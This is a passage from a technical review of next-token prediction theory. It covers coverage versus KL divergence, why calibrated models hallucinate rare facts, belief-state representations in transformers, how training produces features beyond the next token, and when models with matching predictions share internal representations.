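$$\text{Cov}_N(p\,\|\,q)\le\frac{D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\log(N/e)}$$

Suppose the KL divergence over a whole response is 2 nats and $N$ is 148. Then $\log(148/e)$ is about 4, so at most half of the source's responses are 148 or more times less likely under the model than under the source. To lower that bound to 5%, the logarithm would have to be 40, which requires $N$ to be about $6\times10^{17}$ samples.

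The guarantee also weakens for longer texts. The KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats after 200 tokens and 20 nats after 2,000. At 20 nats, the bound for $N=148$ is 5, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1.

Actual coverage can be much better than this. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over the source's responses, while coverage is the fraction of those responses for which $\log(p/q)$ exceeds $\log N$. Suppose a model is perfect on 99% of prompts and loses one nat per token on the remaining 1%. Its KL divergence is 1 nat for responses of 100 tokens and 10 nats for responses of 1,000 tokens, but $\text{Cov}_{148}$ is at most 1% in both cases.

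An even simpler case is a source that outputs 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 observations, there is a 37% chance that 1 has never appeared. If it hasn't, the model that best fits the data gives 1 a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of what the source produces.

Chen and colleagues prove that something similar holds more generally. If a model gives a training response $N$ times less probability than the source does, its log-probability for that response is $\log N$ lower. A model that does this often can't be the one that fits the training data best. Next-token training therefore pushes towards good coverage, and coverage can improve with more data even while the KL divergence remains very large. They call this the coverage principle.

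The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the model's weights gives exactly the data distribution. It also applies to the model that best fits the training data, which real training may not find. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for a language model trained on the web. The paper relaxes the first condition in some cases. On the second, it shows that in a simplified linear model trained with ordinary one-pass gradient descent, coverage can get worse with length. Normalising the size of each update removes this dependence.

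### When a lower loss gives worse results

The researchers also trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs in which some nodes are dead ends. Because a program generates the correct paths, the true probabilities are known, so the researchers could compute the KL divergence and the coverage exactly.

In one experiment, the graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Of the prompts, 94% had only one valid path. Another 5% required a rule that the models couldn't learn from the available data, and for the last 1% the source chose at random among 16 paths. After training, the KL divergence was proportional to path length, but coverage did not depend on it.

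Another experiment shows that coverage can get worse while KL divergence improves. Each graph had four valid paths, but the data used only one of them, selected by one rule for 90% of prompts and by the opposite rule for the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to determine which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn. KL divergence fell throughout finetuning. Coverage improved at first, then got worse as the model became better on the majority of prompts and worse on the rest. When $N$ was large, the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one for best-of-$N$ sampling.

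As a made-up example, suppose an early checkpoint gives the right path a probability of 60% on the majority prompts and 14% on the minority prompts, and a later one gives it 90% and 2%.

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| $\text{Cov}_{20}$ | 0 | 10% |
| Right path in one sample | 55% | 81% |
| Right path among 20 samples | 99.5% | 93% |

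The later checkpoint is better on average and with a single sample. But with 20 samples, the earlier checkpoint almost always finds the right path, while the later one usually fails on the minority prompts. Its poor performance on the minority prompts raises its loss, but by less than its improvement on the majority prompts lowers it.

The experiments show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee better coverage. They don't show that large models lose coverage during pretraining, because the graph models are tiny, with six layers, and the second experiment concerns finetuning. Researchers can't directly measure coverage or the KL divergence for natural text, so the paper proposes choosing between checkpoints with a tournament that counts how often each checkpoint gives a held-out response far less probability than its rivals do.

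### Facts that the data do not determine

Good coverage barely limits what else a model produces. Suppose a model samples from its source distribution 1% of the time and generates nonsense the other 99%. It gives every real response at least 1/100 of the probability the source gives it, so its coverage is perfect for every $N$ above 100. Coverage therefore doesn't measure how often a base model states falsehoods.

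Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some falsehoods are a statistical consequence of fitting a distribution from limited data. They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$, and assume that the training data contain no errors at all. They then imagine a test in which half of the texts come from the source and half are random errors, and the task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of wrong answers and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, then

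$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted texts and the total the source gives them.

The proof has two cases. If the model accepts many errors, it also generates many, because it gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$. If it rejects many valid texts, the source gives a lot of probability to the rejected texts, and a calibrated model must give them about the same total. The valid texts among them get at most $1/|E|$ each, or $|V|/|E|$ altogether, so the rest of that total must go to errors.

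Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much probability in total, scaling down all their probabilities would lower the loss. A small $\delta$ is a much weaker condition than matching the distribution, since a model that gives every text the same probability also satisfies it.

Birthdays are the paper's main example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, the model can't do better than chance on the test, and the bound implies that nearly everything it generates about that birthday will be wrong.

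An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), uses the Good–Turing estimate from statistics to work out how much of a model's output concerns such facts. A birthday statement removed from the training data would be new to a model trained on the rest exactly when it occurs only once. The share of statements that occur once therefore estimates the probability that the next statement from the source will be about a birthday the model has never seen. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model will put about 20% of its probability for birthday statements on unseen birthdays, and almost all of those statements will be false. Kalai and colleagues get the same bound from their inequality and extend it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". The birthdays that occur once indicate how many are missing from the training data, but they aren't necessarily the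 ones the model gets wrong.

A model could easily avoid such errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or reciting only training documents, but it would be a poor model of the source because it would give almost no probability to new text. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes this as a tension between calibration and accuracy on rare facts. Avoiding errors also trades off against coverage. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

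The argument has limits. A model that exactly matched an error-free source would make no errors, so the errors come from a lack of data. Kalai and colleagues say an exact match would take a prohibitive amount. The 2023 paper also found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that usually occur several times, such as the titles of books and articles, or about systematic subjects such as arithmetic. Those errors have other causes, such as a model being unable to represent the pattern.

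Real training data also contain mistakes. If 5% of the pages that give a certain person's birthday have the wrong date, a model that matches those pages exactly will give a wrong date in 5% of its samples. It will also rarely produce a statement of ignorance, since people who don't know a birthday rarely write a page to say so. So even a perfect match would not make a model truthful. A better internal representation could reduce errors in arithmetic, where there is a rule to learn, but it could not supply the birthday of someone the training text never mentions.

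## Why would a model represent more than the next token requires?

Researchers have found that trained transformers represent a good deal of information that doesn't affect their next-token predictions. From the vector at one position, researchers can partly predict tokens several places ahead, and in models trained on board games they can read off pieces that have no bearing on the next move. We might not expect this, because training scores a model only on the probability it gives to the next token, and information that doesn't affect that probability at a given position can't lower the loss there.

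An all-purpose representation would need more information than predicting the next token requires, because most uses of a text depend on more than its next word. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, explains why a perfect predictor would need some of this extra information too.

### Tracking a hidden state

Suppose the tokens come from a hidden Markov model, a process with a few hidden states. At each step, the process emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. In state $S_0$, the process emits 0 and moves to $S_1$. There it emits 1 and moves to $S_R$, where it emits 0 or 1 with equal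 probability and returns to $S_0$.

A predictor that knows these rules still has to work out which state the process is in. Its belief state is the probability it gives to each hidden state after the tokens seen so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the new belief $\eta'$ after a token $x$:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

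The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new probabilities sum to one.

Before the first token, each state has probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. The process can't have started in $S_0$, which only emits 0. It started in $S_1$, emitted 1 and moved to $S_R$ with probability 1/3, since $S_1$ always emits 1. It started in $S_R$, emitted 1 and moved to $S_0$ with probability 1/6, since $S_R$ emits 1 half the time. The total probability of seeing a 1 is therefore 1/2. Dividing each probability by 1/2 gives the updated belief, which is 1/3 in $S_0$, 0 in $S_1$ and 2/3 in $S_R$.

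The next table gives the belief states for three contexts, all with the same next-token probabilities.

| Context | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Probability that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, probability of another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

A model doesn't need to distinguish "1, 0" from "0, 1" to predict the next token, because the next-token probabilities are the same after both. But if the next token is 0, the process must then emit a 1 in the first case and a 0 in the second. A predictor that had kept only its next-token probabilities would have lost the information needed to predict that later token.

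A belief state contains exactly the information a predictor needs to assign probabilities to every possible continuation, however long. This is much more than it needs to predict the next token, but it excludes anything in the past that doesn't affect those probabilities. If two contexts have the same belief state, each continuation is as likely after one as after the other, so an ideal predictor can ignore any other differences between them.

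Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that the best possible next-token prediction requires a recurrent network to keep this information in the single state it carries from one token to the next. The case is harder to make for transformers, because they can use attention to go back to earlier tokens and could in principle recompute what they need when they need it. The researchers hypothesized that transformers form belief states and tested this on small models.

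### Finding belief states in a transformer

The first test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each state has its own token, which it emits 77% of the time, and the process stays in the same state 90% of the time. If the three states start out equally likely, the belief state after an A is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After a second A it is about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while after an A and then a B it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible contexts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

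Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 numbers per position, to predict the next token of this process. They fitted a linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the transformer's last residual-stream vector. The regression reproduced the fractal in fine detail, and its error fell along with the model's loss during training. When they fitted it on only 20% of the contexts, it worked just as well on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it couldn't have produced the fractal from arbitrary vectors.

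The fractal doesn't explain why a model would represent more than the next token requires. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A is always 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state, and the same holds for the other two tokens and states. The belief state therefore contains the same information as the next-token probabilities, so any accurate model has to compute it. The experiment does provide evidence about the form of the representation, because a softmax head needs only a linear readout of the log-probabilities, and a linear readout of the probabilities themselves was not guaranteed.

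The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A predictor of this process can be in 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities, which makes it a better test. A linear readout couldn't recover the belief states well from any single layer of the trained transformer, but it could from the vectors of all the layers joined together. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the model's representations of them ($R^2=0.95$), while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. So this model kept distinctions that the next token didn't require.

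Many of these distinctions had disappeared by the last layer. The head doesn't need them there to predict the next token, and attention at later positions can still read them from earlier layers. A researcher who probed only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the information. But joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes it a more lenient test.

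These results describe what training tends to produce, but a transformer doesn't need linearly readable belief states. Another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts the two-bit process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether their models use the belief states to make predictions, and their processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Natural language would have far more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could hold its beliefs only in a compressed form.

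### Splitting the world into parts

One way to compress a belief about a process is to split it into separate beliefs about each part. Suppose the process has $N$ parts, each with three hidden states. A joint belief needs a probability for every combination of states, which takes $3^N-1$ numbers. A belief about one part takes two numbers, because the third probability follows from the other two, so separate beliefs about all the parts take only $2N$.

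Separate beliefs lose nothing if the parts are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the tokens so far, learning the state of one part would not change the probabilities for the others. Otherwise, they omit how the parts depend on each other. Suppose the tokens imply that two hidden switches are in the same position, but not which position. The joint belief gives probability 1/2 to "both on" and 1/2 to "both off". The separate beliefs give each switch a probability of 1/2 of being on, as if the tokens had provided no information.

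Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers learn joint beliefs about several processes or separate beliefs about each one. They ran five processes in parallel (three Mess3 processes and two of another kind) and merged their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the training data marked a token as a combination. Joint beliefs about the five processes vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs vary in 10.

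Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's vectors. After training, 11 did, whereas representing joint beliefs would have needed 135. The model also represented the parts in nearly orthogonal subspaces, which are sets of directions at right angles to one another, so changing one part barely affects the others. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when measured separately and 12 when measured together, so they overlapped only slightly. This separation was already present in the vectors for individual tokens, before the first block. Results were similar when each process depended on the outputs of those before it, which preserves conditional independence.

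The main model had only 120 numbers per position, too few for the full joint belief, so lack of space could have determined what it represented. But models with 480 numbers per position, more than enough for the full joint belief, behaved in much the same way.

Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones to test whether models would keep separate beliefs about the five processes even when this made predictions worse. Each token is then informative about either all five processes or none, and a predictor can't identify the random ones. This makes beliefs about the processes correlated, so separate beliefs no longer give the best predictions. With 20% of tokens replaced, the model's vectors stayed close to the separate form throughout training. With more noise, they shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps and then slowly expanded.

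The researchers see this as an inductive bias, a built-in preference for representing the world in parts. The evidence for a lasting preference is limited. With little noise, the correct beliefs stay close to the separate form, so abandoning it would improve accuracy only slightly. With more noise, the models did abandon it. The early shrinkage is better evidence, but it may reflect a more general tendency to learn simple structure first, since even without noise the vectors briefly occupied fewer dimensions than the separate beliefs need. Each process's belief state in these experiments also corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of its own next output. The experiments therefore test what form a representation takes, but not whether models keep information that the next token doesn't need.

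Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, add the causal test that the 2024 experiments lacked. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that react to each other's outputs. In the main experiment, a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about each agent with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. They then replaced the part of the vector that held the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. The model's prediction moved about 98% of the way, measured by KL divergence, to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs, so the model was using these beliefs to predict. But the method didn't work for every process they tried, and merging some of the agents' outputs into coarser categories could break the separation.

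### Where the training signal comes from

Belief-state theory describes a perfect predictor, but it doesn't explain how training gets a model there. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps that follow the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) asked which parts of the gradient lead a model to compute features it doesn't need to predict the next token.

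They picked one vector in the residual stream, at position $i$ after block $k$, and sorted the gradient by the route it takes through the network:

$$\nabla L=\nabla L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

In direct learning, the loss on the next token changes the weights that produce the vector at position $i$, because the prediction there depends on that vector. Pre-caching occurs because later positions can read the vector through attention, so their losses also affect how the model computes it. Training can therefore favour storing something at position $i$ that only later predictions use. The rest of the gradient doesn't pass through the vector, but it can still affect what the vector contains because transformers apply the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful elsewhere, the model may learn to compute it there and end up computing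 it at position $i$ too. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

Two changes to training block the indirect routes. Myopic training, a method from earlier work by Wu, Morris and Levine, stops the gradient of each position's loss from reaching the vectors at other positions. Attention can still read those vectors, but the model isn't trained to store information at one position for use at another, which rules out pre-caching. Untied training uses one set of weights for positions before a chosen point and another for positions after it, so features useful only in the later part can't spread to the earlier part through shared weights.

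The researchers tried both on two toy tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In each task, a model first reads ten random tokens. In "majority", it must then produce the most frequent one. In "conditioned majority", it must produce the one that most often came directly after an A. Neither a running count nor a record that the previous token was an A helps to predict the ten random tokens. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on the first predictable token, averaged over ten training runs.

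| Task | Ordinary training | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A model can solve the majority task with a single attention step over all the tokens so far. The conditioned task needs two steps, the first to mark each token that follows an A and the second to collect the marked tokens. The mark is useful only at later positions, and myopic training cuts off the signal from them, so the two-step solution can't develop. Circuit sharing doesn't help either, because the mark doesn't directly improve the next-token prediction at any position.

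On both tasks, linear probes for the "useless" feature in the first ten positions did worst on models with both indirect routes blocked, and restoring either route improved the probes' performance.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of such features comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, with one token for each square. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. The model has to use the earlier moves to predict which moves are legal. In 2023, two groups reported that probes could recover the state of the board from the model's vectors.

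Belief-state theory predicts this, since the current board determines the possible continuations of the game. A disc that makes no difference to the legal moves now may do so several turns later. But later work by Vafa and colleagues found that the model's board was fragile, especially when different boards allowed the same next moves. (The same group has since tested what models of Othello and of planetary orbits carry over to new tasks.)

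Rofin and colleagues tried to explain both findings. They trained a six-layer model on randomly generated games and fitted linear probes to predict the state of each square, coded as 1 for a disc of the player to move, −1 for an opponent's disc and 0 for an empty square. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. The probes did better on useful squares than on useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

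They then retrained the model from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. At each step they measured how far each route's share of the update moved the model's vectors towards their final values, along the direction of the probe for a square. The totals over training measure how much each route contributed to the representation. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these totals.

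| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the interval for direct learning includes zero, as expected. The estimates for both indirect routes are clearly positive, and circuit sharing seems to contribute the most. The model therefore learns these squares, but from a weaker total signal, which fits the finding that it does represent the board, but unevenly. A myopic version of the model trained less stably, never reached the same performance and had a much poorer representation of the board.

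The intervals come from a single training run, so they don't cover the variation between runs. To save computation, the researchers measured only the 16 central squares, and only at every fourth turn. They describe the results for individual squares as noisy. Their model was also smaller than the original.

### What this means for language

Rofin and colleagues also trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53, compared with 3.29 for myopic ones, so pre-caching greatly improves text prediction. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model. These features help predict the next word, and direct learning is enough to produce them. The exception was a token's position in the original story, which the model had to infer from an excerpt. In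 the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did.

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model, so the researchers instead removed features from a finished one, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into many separate features. For each of 14,565 features, they compared how much removing it changed the prediction of the next token with how much it changed later predictions. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more likely than others to have a very high or very low ratio between the two effects. Removing one feature, for class and method definitions in programs, changed later predictions more than 13,000 times as much as it changed the next-token prediction.

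In the same experiment, the researchers fitted linear maps that predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single vector. The maps relied more on features that act mainly on the next token than on features that act mainly on later predictions, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were storing information for later tokens in advance. This is probably because what helps to predict one word often helps to predict the following ones too. Being able to predict future words from a vector is therefore poor evidence that the model is planning them.

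### When training doesn't find the look-ahead it needs

Next-token training may still miss features that a good prediction requires. The standard example is a path-finding task from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). The task uses a path-star graph, which has a central node with several arms, each a chain of nodes. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and must then write out the path between those two nodes.

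Only the first step of the path is hard, because the model has to trace the connections to the far end to choose the right arm. After that, it can look up which node is connected to the previous one. In training, the context always contains the correct path so far, so the model quickly learns this lookup and gets nearly every token right. But it can only guess the first step, and the lookup doesn't help it learn to do better. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

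This is consistent with belief-state theory. Guessing among five equally likely arms gives a loss of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, on the first step, which a model at the minimum of the loss would avoid. Minimizing the loss therefore requires look-ahead here, but training on a limited set of examples fails to produce it.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose a remedy. During training they add a small second network that predicts the transformer's next vector $h_{t+1}$ from its last vector $h_t$ and the next token. The training loss penalises errors in this prediction as well as in the next-token probabilities. The second network can be dropped for normal text generation.

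The extra task penalizes the model for leaving information out of the vector. Suppose both predictions are perfect. Then $h_t$ determines the probabilities of the next token, and together with that token it determines $h_{t+1}$, which determines the probabilities of the token after that, and so on. The vector $h_t$ must therefore contain everything the model needs to predict the rest of the text, which makes it a belief state. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this for a transformer, because later positions can always look up the earlier tokens again.

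Models trained this way on 200,000 examples found the right path close to 100% of the time on path-star graphs with two, five and seven arms. Teoh and colleagues report that none of the alternatives they tested did so on all three graphs. The training set-up helped somewhat, because the second network had to predict vectors far enough ahead to reach the end of the arm.

Another test used Vafa and colleagues' dataset of random taxi routes through Manhattan. Each model received only turn-by-turn directions and had to infer the street map from them. The table compares ordinary next-token training with two methods that predict eight steps further ahead. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens at once, and next-latent prediction trains it to predict its own later vectors.

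| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes after random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation from two routes to one place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of dimensions in the last vector | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

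All three models pass the next-token test perfectly, but the one trained the ordinary way performs worst on detours. Much of the improvement comes from training on tokens further ahead, since multi-token prediction does as well on detours as next-latent prediction. The clearest advantage of next-latent prediction is in treating two routes to the same intersection alike, as a belief state should.

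The pattern was similar on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on next-token prediction solved 33.1% of the test problems. With a horizon of one step, models trained on multi-token prediction solved 39.2% and those trained on next-latent prediction solved 54.8%. With a horizon of eight steps, the scores were 57.3% and 58.7%, respectively.

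The gains are much smaller for language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 58.82% with next-token training. Next-latent prediction gave 58.79% with a one-step horizon and 59.21% with two steps, which the researchers call a modest improvement that isn't consistent across tasks. The more practical benefit was speed. The small network can draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once, which made generation up to 3.3 times faster. But the added pressure towards belief states made the models fit the distribution of their data slightly less well. Perplexity on held-out web text rose from 10.52 with next-token training to 10.83 and 10.88 with next-latent prediction, an increase of about 0.03 nats per token.

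## Do models that predict equally well have the same internal representation?

All three models in the Manhattan experiment passed the next-token test perfectly, yet the ordinary model's last vectors varied in about three times as many dimensions as the next-latent model's. That test checked only the most probable turn. If two models give every token the same probability in every context, their last vectors can differ much less. Real models' probabilities never match exactly, so we also need to know how much the vectors can differ when the probabilities almost match.

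### Models with identical predictions

A softmax head scores a token $y$ by the dot product of the context's last vector $h$ and the token's vector $w_y$. Suppose we multiply every context vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every token vector by the inverse transpose of $A$. The scores don't change:

$$(Ah)^{T}(A^{-T}w_y)=h^{T}A^{T}A^{-T}w_y=h^{T}w_y$$

For example, suppose the context vector $h$ is (2, 1) and the token vectors for "tea" and "coffee" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their scores are 2 and 1. We can multiply the first coordinate of every context vector by 10 and halve the second, then divide the first coordinate of every token vector by 10 and double the second. The context vector becomes (20, 0.5), "tea" becomes (0.1, 0) and "coffee" becomes (0, 2), but the scores are still 2 and 1. Adding one fixed vector to all the token vectors also leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged,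 because it shifts every score in a context by the same amount.

Work by Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) and Roeder and colleagues (2021) showed that, under a diversity condition, models of the same width have no other freedom. The proof is short. Pick a reference token $y_0$. The softmax formula gives

$$\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{q(y_0\mid x)}=h(x)^{T}(w_y-w_{y_0})$$

If two models agree on every probability, they agree on the left side for every context $x$ and token $y$. Let $M$ be the number of entries in each vector. Choose $M$ tokens and make their differences $w_y-w_{y_0}$ the columns of a matrix $L$ for one model and $L'$ for the other. Then $L^{T}h(x)=L'^{T}h'(x)$, and if $L$ is invertible,

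$$h(x)=L^{-T}L'^{T}h'(x)$$

So a single matrix turns one model's context vectors into the other's. The diversity condition requires the token differences to span the whole vector space, which makes $L$ invertible for a suitable choice of tokens. It also requires the context vectors to span the space, which makes the combined matrix invertible. The condition is easy to satisfy. A model with 768 numbers per vector needs 769 tokens with independent differences, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

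An invertible linear map preserves everything that a linear probe can read. If a probe extracts the tense of a sentence from one model's last vectors, a transformed probe extracts it equally well from the other model's. But the map can change distances and angles. For example, if three contexts have vectors (2, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 1), the first context's nearest neighbour is the third before the stretching in the example above and the second after it.

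In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) dropped the diversity condition. Suppose the context vectors have a third coordinate, but every token vector has a zero there. That coordinate doesn't affect the predictions, so one model could use it for the length of the text and another could fill it with noise. They proved that two models make identical predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that affect the scores. Everything outside those parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. The result also covers models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions, as long as the models share a vocabulary. The parts that affect the scores still have the same number of dimensions in both models, because that number depends only on the predictions.

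This helps explain why researchers find the same regularities in so many models. For example, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part that affects the scores, the two differences are parallel exactly when some constant $\beta$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(\text{easy}\mid x)}{q(\text{easiest}\mid x)}=\beta\,\log\frac{q(\text{lucky}\mid x)}{q(\text{luckiest}\mid x)}$$

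for every context $x$. Since this equation involves only probabilities, all models with the same predictions have the regularity or none do. They prove similar results for some kinds of linear probing, again provided that the property depends only on the part of the vectors that affects the scores.

The theorems apply only to the last vector before the head. A lookup table and a program that adds could produce the same vector through completely different steps. The belief-state research includes an actual example, a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts its process perfectly without the linear belief states that trained models form. The theorems also require exactly equal predictions, which training can't achieve. As Marconato and colleagues point out, many texts have zero probability in the source, and a softmax head can't assign a probability of exactly zero.

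### When predictions almost agree

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their representations are related by something close to a linear map.

Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the token vectors lie around a circle, all with the same length $\rho$, and each context vector points towards the token it predicts, so the contexts form one cluster per token. In the second model, the tokens are arranged differently around the circle, and each cluster has moved with its token. Each context still has the same top prediction and is at the same angle to that token's vector, but the token has different neighbours. With a suitable rearrangement, no linear map turns one model's context vectors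 into the other's.

The two models disagree about the less likely tokens, but as $\rho$ grows, the top token's probability approaches 1 and the others' probabilities approach 0. The context vectors do not change. The table shows simulation results. The mean canonical correlation would be 1 if a linear map connected the two sets of vectors perfectly.

| Length of token vectors ($\rho$) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
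|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.318 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.317 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.318 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.317 |

The KL divergence is small despite the disagreement because it weights each token by its probability. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.9998. One gives "dog" 0.00019 and "car" 0.00001, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005 nats, even though "dog" is 19 times as likely as "car" in one model and "car" is 19 times as likely as "dog" in the other. The vectors depend on the ratios between unlikely tokens as much as on the ratios between likely ones.

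The last column of the table is a distance that Nielsen and colleagues designed to catch this. Its main term compares the log-probabilities that two models, $p$ and $p'$, give to each token across contexts:

$$\max_{y}\sqrt{\text{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]}$$

Here $\psi(y;p)$ is the standard deviation, across contexts, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$. The worst token determines the maximum, however rare that token is. The full distance adds similar terms for the reference token and for variation across tokens. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where 0 means a perfect match up to a restricted kind of linear map.

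This bound is very loose for a language model. With 768 numbers per vector, it is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00065. Training also doesn't optimize for a small value of this distance, because the loss gives rare tokens little weight.

The construction requires the next token to be nearly certain in every context, but in natural text many contexts have several plausible next tokens. A token with negligible probability after one context may also be quite likely after another, which restricts where its vector can lie. Language models' representations can therefore probably vary less than this example suggests, but Nielsen and colleagues do not prove such a limit in terms of the KL divergence.

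They also looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels. Each network's final vector had only two dimensions. In one training run, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, while in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks was 0.55, although their test losses were almost identical, at 1.19 and 1.18. The KL divergence between them was more than 1.1 nats, so they performed equally well without making nearly equal predictions.

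In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to label points in a plane by their direction from the centre. They varied the width of the hidden layers from 16 to 256, trained 20 networks at each width, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Wider networks had predictions that were closer by the new distance, and their representations were more alike. The larger Pythia models' predictions also agreed better across runs with different random starts than the smallest models' did. Larger models seem to vary less between training runs, even though the loss alone doesn't require it.

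### The same loss with different transfer

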